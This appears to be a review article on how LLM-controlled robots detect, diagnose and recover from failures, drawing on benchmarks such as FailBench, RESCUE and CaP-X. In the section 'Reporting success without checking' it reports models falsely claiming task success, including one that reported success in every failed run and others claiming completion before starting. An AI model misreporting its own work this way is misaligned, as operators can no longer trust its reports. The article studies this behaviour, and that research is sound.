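A supervisor that rescues 20% of the episodes that would have failed and spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded would raise a VLA's success rate from 7% to about 25%, but lower another's from 90% to 83%. The RoboDojo VLA was close to the first case, so the supervisor had many failures to rescue and few successes to spoil. MolmoAct was already good at its 40 tasks, and the supervisors did more harm than good there. A better supervisor would rescue more episodes and spoil fewer. GPT-6 Astra may be one, since it is newer than any model in Anthropic's study, but nobody has run the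 two sets of models on the same tasks with the same VLA.

### Newer models gain more from later tries

Berman and colleagues also compared first and later tries at two tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with two flippers. Average results on the first try were similar across generations of Claude, with the oldest models very slightly ahead. The newer models pulled ahead on later tries, after seeing how the first had failed. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, because many of its first tries at the pendulum were already good.

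Models released since then had similar results on Xie and colleagues' benchmark, which is built around hidden traps. In these runs, the models kept their history between attempts. The last column again gives the share of failures that later attempts removed.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% | 67% |
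| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% | 14% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, at the top of the table, did equally well on the first attempt, but Opus 5.5 then completed more of the tasks it had failed. Luck doesn't explain that difference, though it could explain why the weaker models gained less from later attempts, since each of their attempts was less likely to work. The gap between models was widest on tasks that chain several traps together. Xie and colleagues found that the weaker agents completed at most 11% of these, even with three attempts.

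A newer version of a model can improve at some tasks and get worse at others. One of Anthropic's navigation tests put invisible walls between a four-legged robot and a goal it could see, so the robot had to find a way around walls it could detect only by bumping into them. Success fell from 15% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 3% with Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on a test of correcting its own incomplete turns and 11 points higher on finding its way back to the start. Berman and colleagues take this to mean that the newer model is better at correcting itself but worse at replanning around things it can't see.

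That reading may be right, but this was the largest drop among the eleven tasks, and the largest of many differences tends to exaggerate any real change. Berman and colleagues list 100 trials for each model and condition in these tests. If they spread those over all eleven tasks, each task had only about nine trials, and chance alone could produce a drop this large.

In another of these tests, practice helped the models learn one route but did not make them better planners in general. Each model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command in advance. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, and Opus models improved over several. On a longer, harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial after 20 practice runs.

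### Getting more from the same steps

A robot that makes fewer mistakes, or notices them sooner, needs fewer extra steps. Wang and colleagues tested this in *JustRUA* by changing the software that connects GPT-6 Astra to the robot while keeping the limit at 500 control steps. They added one change at a time and kept those that helped.

| Change, added to those above it | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
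| RoboDojo's official software | 29.7 | 22.5% |
| Keep every image from the episode | 34.7 | 27.1% |
| Stop each motion after 20 control steps | 38.0 | 31.0% |
| Report finger positions and forces | 39.8 | 33.3% |
| Add distances estimated from the images | 42.4 | 35.4% |
| Let the model calculate positions in code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% |

Stopping each motion after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds, gave the model a new image sooner. Previously, a faulty motion plan could sweep the arm across the table before the next image arrived. The change raised the score on precision tasks from 9.4 to 25.0. Letting the model choose the length of each motion gave almost the same overall score, so the exact limit seems to matter less than the chance to check a new image.

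The last change also removed a separate limit of 100 decisions per episode, so the 8-point gain can't be attributed to the code alone. One episode suggests that the code helped. The robot had to put three tubes in a rack. Without code, it used all 500 steps and scored 40. With code, it calculated the positions of the tubes and holes from the camera images and placed all three tubes in 496 steps, with fewer decisions.

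Wang and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. The 22.5% in the first row also comes from a separate, larger evaluation. The overall rise is still large, given that the model and the number of control steps stayed the same.

Extra steps help least when a robot keeps failing at the same point. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robot arms, GPT-6 Astra and two other agents used their whole budget in 82% to 94% of their failed runs. For the five agents with detailed timings, about half of the failed runs got stuck, meaning that the agent failed at least three times at one step and spent at least a third of the run on it. A larger budget would probably do little for those runs unless the agent worked out why that step kept failing.

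## Can the robot tell that it has failed, and why?

A new plan relies on the robot's current estimate of the scene, which can be wrong. Suppose the camera software places a cup 5 cm to the left of its actual position. The first grasp misses, the robot detects that its hand is empty, and the planner writes a new plan that is sensible but uses the same wrong position, so the next grasp misses too.

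Four kinds of error can mislead a recovery loop:

| Error | Example | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The hand is empty, but the robot judges that it holds the cup | Goes on to the cupboard |
| False alarm | The cup is on the shelf, but the robot judges that it is missing | Reaches in again and may knock the cup over |
| Wrong cause | The cup is stuck to the counter, but the robot blames a loose grip | Squeezes harder |
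| Wrong location or identity | The robot takes a sugar bowl for the cup | Carries out a good plan on the wrong object |

A robot that mistakes a failure for a success (a false success) never replans, while a false alarm makes it replan unnecessarily. The other two errors don't prevent replanning but misdirect it.

### Judging success from a recording

Many recovery loops ask a vision-language model whether an action worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Each model received the instruction and a video or still images, then classified the attempt as a success or a failure. About three quarters of the failures were not staged.

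The researchers scored the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: the share of failures a model recognises and the share of successes it recognises. With *d* for the share of failures it catches and *f* for the share of successes it wrongly flags, as in the earlier probability model,

balanced accuracy = (d + (1 − f)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so a model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores 50%. On ordinary accuracy, a model that always answers "failure" can score much higher if most of the recordings are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the recordings in that test were failures. On a set of 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures, which gave it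 a balanced accuracy of 53%.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy. The gain from a single retry is p(1 − p)(d − f), and d − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy is the only property of the detector that affects the gain. For a robot that succeeds half the time, a perfect detector would add 25 percentage points to the success rate, a 77% detector 13.5 points, and a 60% detector 5 points.

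The scores varied widely with the kind of recording:

| Recordings | Best model | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with staged mistakes | 95% | 72% |
| Moving items from bin to bin | 89% | 61% |
| Tests of robot models in several laboratories | 73% | 62% |
| Many skills, with a person steering the robot | 71% | 57% |
| Assembly with close-fitting parts | 60% | 52% |

Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence each judgement needs. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on whether two things were in contact. For example, a peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is fully in.

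The 60% score on assembly comes from 124 recordings, so the true figure could plausibly be about 9 points higher or lower. Another Google model, Gemma 4, scored 65% on the same recordings when the researchers blacked out everything except the part of the image that mattered. With either score, a robot doing this kind of assembly would gain little from retries that depend on such a judge.

The researchers could read Gemma 4's written reasoning, and its errors leaned towards judging failed attempts as successful. The reasoning often mentioned something doubtful but still concluded that the robot had succeeded. On a failed stacking attempt, it ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another recording, the gripper dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as visible inside the empty bowl. It also judged that a bolt had been inserted when the robot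 had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. These examples come from an informal review of a small share of the errors, so they don't show how common each type is.

In this test, all five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the gaps were negligible. Guardian, one of the two models with a negligible gap, did well on the two sources its developers had built. Without those sources, it scored 60%, compared with 64% for its base model.

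The 13 models did not include GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models, which may be better judges. The problem still occurs in GPT-6 Astra's robot runs.

### Reporting success without checking

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated robot that had to hang mugs on pegs. In the head camera's image, a mug's handle overlapped a peg, and GPT-6 Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging. It did not check that the peg passed through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. When the model later tried to pick up the mug, it made a similar mistake by assuming that the fingers had made contact because they had closed.

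In another task, it moved four eggs from a basket to a holder and reported that they were all seated, but the simulator recorded a failure with partial credit.

A language model can wrongly report success even with perfect perception. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reports on their own work with the simulator's record. The models controlled a mobile robot in a simulated two-room home through tools for looking, moving, grabbing and placing. The looking tool read object positions directly from the simulator, so the models could not misread an image. When a model judged that it had finished, it reported whether the task had succeeded.

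All four models did well at putting three objects on a shelf. The next task, swapping a mug and a cube, was harder because the robot could hold only one object at a time and had to set one aside before moving the other.

| Model | Runs of the swap task | Actual success | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 100% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 306 | 75.5% | 75 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 | 66.2% | 108 |
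| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 44.4% | 45 |

DeepSeek reported success in every run, including the 75 that failed. It detected none of its failures (*d* = 0), so better replanning could not have helped it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen also overestimated their success. Claude had no failures, but it also had far fewer runs. Some failures were refusals, in which a model claimed to have done the task before starting it.

These are 2025 models, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran in compressed versions that may have been less capable. Still, the cause was not a lack of information, because a model that had called the looking tool near the shelf before filing its report would have seen where the mug and the cube were.

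A false report can also damage later attempts. The system labelled each report with the model's own verdict and stored it in a memory that the model could search when it met a similar task. The model could therefore retrieve a failed method marked as a success. Shaji and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Qwen's success on the swap task fell slightly as its memory grew.

One remedy is to have a separate model do the checking. The GPT-6 Astra report tested a second agent on RoboDojo that judged the result of each action and advised the main agent to continue, adjust or retry. Success rose from 15.6% to 24.7%, with only 7% more tokens. That is 11 more successes in 126 episodes, which could still be due to chance. The second agent's advice, as well as its judgement of results, may have contributed to the gain.

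### Noticing the failure but not the cause

A robot that detects a failure still has to identify what is wrong. In a simulated jigsaw task, GPT-6 Astra moved four pieces together and reported that they formed the required rectangle. It also detected that the episode had not ended, which meant that the simulator had not registered the task as complete. The model kept adjusting the pieces, but it could not identify the remaining gap and ended up moving the pieces apart again. A robot in a kitchen would not have even that signal, because nothing there ends the episode when the job is done.

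Older systems made similar mistakes with simpler problems. In a 2024 kitchen simulation, a kettle stood in front of a microwave and the robot failed to open the microwave door. A vision-language model gave five explanations. Three named the kettle as the cause, one named a cabinet door, and one was inconclusive. A language model then combined them and chose the cabinet door, so the robot went to the cabinet and never moved the kettle.

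In a related test, a red bar through the handles held a cabinet shut. GPT-4 received a list of object positions from the simulator and had to say what was keeping the door closed. It answered that nothing was in the way and suspected a mechanical fault. The cause of this error may have been missing information rather than poor reasoning, because the list gave only a single point for each object and no shapes, and the point for the bar was about 15 cm from the handle. A person reading the same list might also have missed the bar, whereas a photograph would have shown it at once.

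A correct diagnosis is not always enough. In another run with the same cabinet, the system did identify the bar. The language model then gave the arm's controller two goals, to bring the hand to the bar and to move the bar away, but marked the first as the main one. The controller stopped when the hand reached the bar, and the bar stayed in place.

### Valid plans that fail on the floor

In service robots, perception and *localisation*, the robot's estimate of its own position, can cause most of the failures. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara (2026) gave a Toyota robot ten spoken-style household commands in a four-room test home. The language model produced a valid plan every time, but the robot completed only six tasks.

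Sim and colleagues describe three of the four failures:

| Task | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch green tea | The vision software did not find the bottle in the room's lighting | Recognition |
| Guide a person identified by shirt colour | The person was in view throughout, but the software did not identify them within 30 seconds | Recognition |
| Follow a waving person | Errors in the robot's estimate of its position left it away from where it should have been | Localisation |

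They do not describe the fourth failure. They sorted failures into recognition, navigation and manipulation and found none in manipulation, so the fourth must also have been in recognition or navigation. Ten trials are too few to estimate how common each type is.

The robot had no replanning loop, so the test doesn't show whether one would have saved these tasks, though the details suggest it might have saved some. When the software failed to find the bottle, it returned an empty result, which was a clear sign of trouble. A planner could have sent the robot to another side of the table to look again, and the researchers propose something similar. A planner told only that the step had failed might have repeated the search from the same spot in the same light.

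The position error is harder to handle because the robot had no sign that its estimate was wrong, and a new plan based on that estimate would have started with the same offset.

### Better views

If the robot cannot see the part of the scene that matters, it can sometimes move a camera. The GPT-6 Astra report compares two attempts by real robots to put a flower in a vase. In both, the gripper held the stem from above, so that arm's wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase. The one-armed robot had no other close-up view and dropped the flower beside the vase. The two-armed robot moved its free arm until the wrist camera on that arm pointed at the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower.

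The comparison is suggestive, but the robots differed in more than their number of cameras, and the successful attempt came from a set of demonstrations in which every reported run succeeded. It is still interesting because GPT-6 Astra chose to move the second camera without having seen an example. People who steer a robot by hand usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so recordings of their work rarely show a robot moving its camera to see better. A VLA trained on those recordings has little chance to learn to do this.

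A model can miss a failure even when some of its camera views show it. In one *FailBench* recording, a robot had to pick up some grapes. In one view the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's fingers, but the other two showed them still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

Zooming in on images the robot already has can help a model judge whether an action worked. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model find the part of the image that would show whether an attempt had worked, then cropped images from fixed cameras to that region. Gemini 3 Flash's average balanced accuracy rose by about 2 points. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. It helped most with wide shots of small objects, raising the score by 11 points on one simulated source. On assembly, the score rose only from 57% to 59%.

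### Touch, force and a small tug

Force and touch sensors are an obvious way to address the cases that cameras handle worst, because they detect contact more easily. There is still little evidence that they help language models. Four of the sources in *FailBench* include force readings or sound, but the test used only images. In the *JustRUA* experiments, adding finger positions and forces brought only a small gain that could have been noise.

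The lack of such readings can also put the hardware at risk. On a real robot with many-fingered hands, finger joints stalled under load while GPT-6 Astra repeated its grasps. The model had no direct reading of the load. Its only safeguard was a temperature limit of 62 °C that it had set itself, and the hand reached that limit before the attempt stopped.

A force sensor can't always identify why an action failed. It can detect that a cabinet door resists a pull, but a lock, a bar through the handles and a sticky hinge may all produce similar readings.

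A robot can sometimes check for contact without a new sensor by trying to move the object and watching the result. DiMuRe tests a new grasp this way, by checking that the object moves with the gripper. A still image of closed fingers may be ambiguous, but an object left behind on the table is easy to see. Since the models in *FailBench* judged motion much better than contact, a small tug on a mug or a peg may reveal more than a longer look at it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with those models, and a tug can undo a fragile success.

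### Detectors that watch the robot model

A VLM judge usually assesses the scene from outside. Another kind of detector monitors the internal activity or planned movements of the VLA controlling the robot, and raises an alarm during the attempt.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, built a detector that tracks which objects influence the VLA's movements. It divides the camera image into patches and computes how much each patch affects the next action. The share of attention on an object *o* is

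s*ₒ* = Σ*ₚ* a*ₚ* c*ₚₒ*

where a*ₚ* is the attention on patch *p* and c*ₚₒ* is the fraction of that patch the object covers. If a patch with 50% of the attention lies wholly on a bowl, and another with 20% lies half on it, the bowl's share is 60%.

The detector groups these shares into four: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. It then compares how the four shares change over time with how they changed in a recorded successful run, allowing for differences in speed. One measure rises if attention departs from the pattern of the successful run, and another stays high if the robot stalls before completing that pattern. If either remains above its threshold for three seconds, the robot stops. The detector learns its thresholds from successful runs alone, so it needs no examples of failure.

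In simulated kitchen tasks with reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 87% to 100% of failed episodes, depending on which of four vision-language-action models (VLAs) controlled the robot. It wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful episodes. Stops typically came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode, leaving time for another try.

These figures are far better than the VLM judges' scores, but the task was easier. The detector had a successful example of each task, the objects always started in the same places, and the simulator supplied their exact outlines. Rewording an instruction may also send a VLA to the wrong object, which is exactly the kind of error this detector is designed to catch. It would probably have more trouble detecting failures where the VLA attends to the right object but the arm fails physically, such as when a grasp slips, because the attention pattern could look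 much like that of a successful run. VLM judges also have trouble detecting these failures.

Other detectors miss different kinds of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks whether the VLA's successive movement plans agree with each other and measures how unusual its internal activity is. The agreement check was more accurate overall. But a robot stuck in a loop can make the same bad plan every time, and in such cases the activity measure caught more failures. Only the combination worked reliably across real and simulated tasks.

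Combining detectors can also add false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports tests in which a robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. A check for inconsistent movements caught 99% of the failures in which the robot behaved erratically. Adding a VLM raised this to 100%, but the combined system gave false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The VLM had little left to catch in these tests, and would be more useful when a robot moves smoothly and without hesitation but does the wrong thing.

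### What an alarm is worth

An accurate alarm helps only if the robot can respond usefully. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by saving the state of a simulator throughout each episode, so that the researchers could return to any saved point and see what would have happened if the robot had continued or tried a recovery move. The recovery move was a fixed script in which the robot paused, lowered and released any object it was holding, and backed away before the VLA took over again.

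In one set of tests, the VLA failed in 66 of 481 episodes. The researchers counted a saved point as recoverable if a cautious estimate gave at least an even chance of success from there. Such a point existed in 14 of the 66 failures if the robot could only continue, and in 34 if it could also use the recovery move. In the other 32, neither response met that threshold at any saved point, so even a perfect alarm would have had no good response to trigger. In some other tests, the recovery move made success less likely.

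The robot can also stop and start again from a reset scene. In the researchers' cost model, a failed attempt runs until the time limit and then leads to a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the rest of a doomed attempt, while a false alarm costs a reset and a second attempt at a task that was going well. If a share F of attempts fail, alarms pay for themselves only when the false-alarm rate is below

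f\* = F / (1 − F) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

The robot failed in 66 of 481 episodes, or about 0.16 failures for every success. If, hypothetically, a false alarm does five times as much harm as a correct alarm does good, a detector that catches every failure is worth using only if it raises false alarms in less than about 3% of successful episodes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated false-alarm limits of 2.0% to 3.3% for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. None of the real detectors in their main comparisons did better than letting the robot run to the end.

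Detectors can still be useful. The limit rises with the failure rate, so many more false alarms would be acceptable on a robot that fails half the time. The calculation also assumes that waiting does no harm. If a failing robot might break something, stopping it early is worth more than the time saved. But even a false-stop rate of 3% to 5% may be too high for a robot that rarely fails.

### When another look helps

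Looking again helps when the evidence is available and the robot hasn't used it. The models that reported a successful swap could have checked with one tool call, and a second camera might have shown that the mug's handle was not on the peg. A failed action can also narrow down what the robot needs to look for. In the 2024 tests with the blocked cabinet and microwave, the system spotted the obstacle before trying the door in only three of five runs with the cabinet and two of five with the microwave. Once it knew that the door had not opened, it could look for a reason for that instead of checking for anything that might go wrong.

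Going over the same images again helps much less. Navasardyan and colleagues had the three best models vote on each recording. The vote scored 78% overall, compared with 76% for the best model alone. On assembly, the vote scored only 55%. More reasoning didn't help Gemma 4 either. It reasoned at greater length when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because it wrote more about the hard cases without finding the missing evidence.

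Sometimes no view or movement available to the robot will show whether it has failed. GPT-6 Astra tried to insert a plug into a socket 11 times on three real robots and never succeeded. On one robot, the plug's pins and the socket were hard to see, and the arm could not easily reach the positions that would have shown them. On another, the model pushed in small steps, and each step moved the plug less than the last. This could mean either that the plug was almost fully inserted or that its pins were pressing against the face of the socket. The model stopped, backed off by 2.2 mm and accurately reported the insertion as unverified. The operator recorded the attempt as a failure.

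## What if the robot lacks the ability the task needs?

A robot can notice a failure, correctly identify its cause and still have no action that would fix it. Three gaps can cause this.

| Gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable skill | The robot can pick things up and put them down, but cannot turn a key | A new skill, written or trained |
| A skill too imprecise for the task | The arm is accurate to half a centimetre, but the plug needs a millimetre | Better control, sensing or calibration |
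| A body that cannot do it | The shelf is out of reach, or the jar is too heavy for the grip | Other hardware, a tool or a helper |

Replanning changes which skills the robot uses and in what order, so it can't get the robot to turn a key if none of its skills can do that. In *HomeBody* (2026), Huh, Gu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a humanoid by calling skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen, but somebody would have to add a new skill before it could open a tight jar lid. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) puts SayCan's planning accuracy at 84%, but each step of a correct plan still needed a skill trained in advance.

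Imprecision is less obvious, because the robot does have a skill with the right name. Every plan for plugging in a lamp ends with the insertion, so no plan can be more reliable than the insertion itself. To take made-up numbers, suppose an arm's random errors have a standard deviation σ of 5 mm in each sideways direction. The chance that it lands within a distance *t* of its target is

1 − e^(−*t*²/2σ²)

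With 2 cm of room, as for a cup on a shelf, the robot's chance of success on each try is over 99.9%. With 1 mm, as for a plug, it is 2%, and the robot would need about 35 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. If the error is the same every time, more tries may never help.

A robot can complete some tasks even when its movements are inaccurate. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a humanoid successfully picked up a plush toy and dropped it on the table in one run, although all 26 of its arm motions stalled short of their targets or timed out. The typical error was about 4 degrees. With half a metre of arm beyond the joint, that would put the hand 3.5 cm off, which hardly matters for a plush toy.

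Replanning helps when the robot can achieve the goal without the missing ability. On one real arm, GPT-6 Astra kept trying to grasp a cup by its handle, even from positions the arm could barely reach, unless the prompt named other places to hold it. The arm could do the task, but the model had not looked for an easier grasp. In a simulated flat, the model used one of a robot's arms to hold a refrigerator open, and the door blocked the other arm from the bacon inside. When the robot let go to reach in, the door swung shut. Standing somewhere else might have let it reach the bacon without a longer arm.

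### Blocks, cloth and plugs

The same report describes trials on eight real robots. GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations, only written context such as joint limits and, on some robots, advice about the task. Three of the robots were single arms with simple grippers, and all three attempted similar kinds of task:

| Task | Franka 3 | Franka Panda | PiPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking or nesting objects | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
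| Folding a towel | – | 2 of 2 | – |
| Folding other cloth | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

The researchers report 17 successes in 18 trials of rigid pick-and-place. Twelve of those trials, all successful, are in the first row. The other six seem to be attempts to pick up toys with many-fingered hands, and five succeeded. Three of those five relied on grasp routines written by people, so the 12 out of 12 is clearer evidence of what the model can do alone. By the Wilson method, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

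The folding results are weaker evidence of ability than they appear. Each operator judged the cloth by a different standard, and on the PiPER a small layered packet counted as success even with wrinkles. Both failures on the Franka 3 ended in execution errors, and the researchers note that a gripper folding thin cloth easily touches the table, which halts that robot. The Panda's one success with dark-blue cloth took more than three hours.

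Plug insertion failed all 11 times, but other robots can do it. The survey *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes one system that inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that connect flexible cables to battery packs. But Rivière and Denain found little evidence that such abilities carry over to new objects. One robot that unlocked a door and a lockbox seemed to have trained on those particular locks, and nobody had shown it opening others.

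In simulation, GPT-6 Astra also plugged in a charger in all five episodes when given ten demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps. It had failed all 50 episodes in an earlier published run without demonstrations. The simulated success shows that the model can work out the required movements when it has examples, but the real arms might still be unable to carry them out, since simulated contact may be more forgiving.

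### Hands that needed a grasp routine

The researchers tested how much a ready-made skill helps on a robot with two many-fingered hands. GPT-6 Astra had presets for opening and closing the hands. When it wrote its own code for grasping a toy, it failed in all three hour-long trials. Summarising its failures did not help, and a fourth attempt with a hint from a person also failed. With grasp scripts written by a person, it succeeded in all three trials, taking 9 to 26 minutes.

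The robot had the same hands and camera in both conditions, so it was physically able to grasp the toy. In the failed trials, it lacked the grasping routine. With three trials in each condition, a split this complete would still occur about one time in ten if the scripts made no difference (Fisher's exact test), though the fourth failure strengthens the evidence a little.

Even with a human-written script for grasping a bottle, the robot succeeded in one of three trials, and only after a person gave it feedback in the last ten minutes.

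The robotics company Physical Intelligence argues that explaining a physical skill to a machine is like explaining the violin to a beginner, who must still practise. The toy trials only partly support this. A hint didn't help, but a script that spelled out the grasp did, even though the robot hadn't practised.

### Five rounds of practice and no laundry

Artificial Analysis lets language models practise before they are tested in AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark it released in November 2026. The models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model first runs five practice episodes in a row, each in a new scene, and keeps only the files it writes, such as notes, code and skills. It then attempts ten test episodes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Each test episode starts from a fresh copy of those files, so the model can use what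 it learned in practice but not what it learned in earlier test episodes.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Its success rate varied sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Those four tasks account for about 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in about 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

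No model finished an episode with even one item of laundry in the washing machine. The models made 90 attempts in total to load the dishwasher and put five dishes in the rack. Artificial Analysis describes some skills as mature and others as missing from every model.

These are success rates after practice, so by themselves they don't show how much the practice helped. For laundry, it clearly wasn't enough. Practice can help a great deal in other cases, as it did when GPT-6 Astra wrote itself instructions in Sharma and colleagues' tests. A model can use notes from failed attempts to rule out bad approaches, but it can't write down a working grasp if it never finds one.

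At least one language model has handled clothes successfully. On a real wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers, GPT-6 Astra put clothes into a basket in its one reported run, which took 25 minutes. However, an open basket is an easier target than the drum of a washing machine, and a single run is not enough to measure reliability.

### Building the missing skill in code

A model that writes code can go beyond the skills on its list. Naouali and colleagues' system, for instance, corrected a faulty grasp by rewriting the program that moved the arm.

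Whether a robot can do something may depend on how the model controls it. In tests by Berman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated four-legged robot balanced by setting its motor commands directly, but could not make it stand up. When models wrote Python controllers instead, the stronger ones did reasonably well at getting it to stand. But Opus 4.6 never got the robot up in episodes that started with it on its back. No model made a collapsed humanoid stand, whether it gave direct commands, wrote a controller or trained one.

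On a real robot, code can also issue commands faster than a language model can. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could issue one every few seconds.

A model that programs a robot quickly may still struggle to make it move precisely. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 completed a set of robot-dog programming tasks about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team had the year before, but it still struggled to make the robot move a beach ball precisely.

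Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured how much models depend on building blocks that people have prepared. They had 12 models write control programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms. Each model made 100 attempts per task in each condition. High-level blocks bundle many operations into one function. Low-level blocks do smaller jobs, such as finding an object in an image or calculating the joint angles that bring the hand to a given position. In the single-program conditions, the researchers removed help step by step:

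| Condition | Building blocks | Object positions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera data | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Estimated from camera data | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated from camera data | No |

Average success fell at each step from S1 to S4. Programs that did not run explain only part of the drop, so the models also wrote code that ran but failed physically. Human-written scripts averaged 88.5% success, and no model matched that in S4 with a single program. The comparison favors the human programmers because they could test and debug their scripts first.

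Fu and colleagues then let the models observe the result and write another program, without resetting the scene. Error messages and printed output raised success for most models. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone. The best results came from adding a separate vision-language model that described in words what had changed and whether the task was complete. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level blocks than it had with high-level blocks and a single program. Several rounds of feedback can therefore make up for missing high-level skills, at least when the low-level blocks are good enough to build them from. The gain also includes the benefit of extra attempts, which the test did not separate from the benefit of better programs.

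The same team built *CaP-Agent0* from these results. It adds a step at every turn that generates several candidate programs and merges them into one. It also adds a library of nine general helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro extracted from successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human scripts on four of the seven tasks.

That is good evidence that models can build reusable skills, but the library came from successful programs by all 12 models on the same seven tasks, so a single robot facing a new task would not have had it. The human scripts also ran once, whereas CaP-Agent0 could look at the result and try again.

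Some of its successes involved recovery of the kind a fixed script lacks. In a household simulator, a robot had to find and pick up a radio in one task and a soda can in another, with 25 trials of each:

| Task | One program, low-level blocks | Human script | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up radio | 24% | 36% | 56% |
| Pick up soda can | 32% | 72% | 72% |

CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view when it came too close to the radio and lost sight of it, and calculated a new grasp when the robot knocked the can over. But on a harder set of 30 tabletop tasks, average success was only 12% to 26% when objects had swapped places, and 14% to 18% when the instruction named a different object. The system's models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

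Training can help more than feedback within one attempt. Fu and colleagues took a small Qwen model and trained it for 50 rounds on each of three tasks, rewarding programs that succeeded in simulation. On a real arm, with 25 trials per task, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% at lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% at stacking. The building blocks stayed the same, so the model had become better at combining them. This method learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it would learn little from a task like the laundry unless the reward also gave credit for partial progress.

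### Missing ability, bad luck or poor perception?

A failed attempt looks much the same whether the robot was unlucky, misjudged a position or could never have succeeded. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one thing and try again.

| What changes | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The first failure was bad luck |
| The robot receives exact object positions | Perception was at fault |
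| A tested skill replaces the model's own | The skill was missing or too imprecise |
| A person steers the same robot | The body is capable of the task |

Fu and colleagues tested perception by comparing conditions S1 and S2, and the toy-grasping trials tested the skill. The last test would keep perception the same only if the person worked from the robot's cameras alone.

Repetition can rule out bad luck only up to a point. Suppose a share *h* of tasks is impossible for a robot and the rest work with probability *p* on each attempt. After *n* failures in a row, the probability that this task is impossible is

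*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Repeated failure distinguishes an impossible task from an easy one much better than from a very hard one. If a fifth of tasks are impossible and each attempt at the others succeeds 40% of the time, a task that has failed 11 times in a row is 99% likely to be impossible. If attempts at the others succeed only 5% of the time, that likelihood is 31%.

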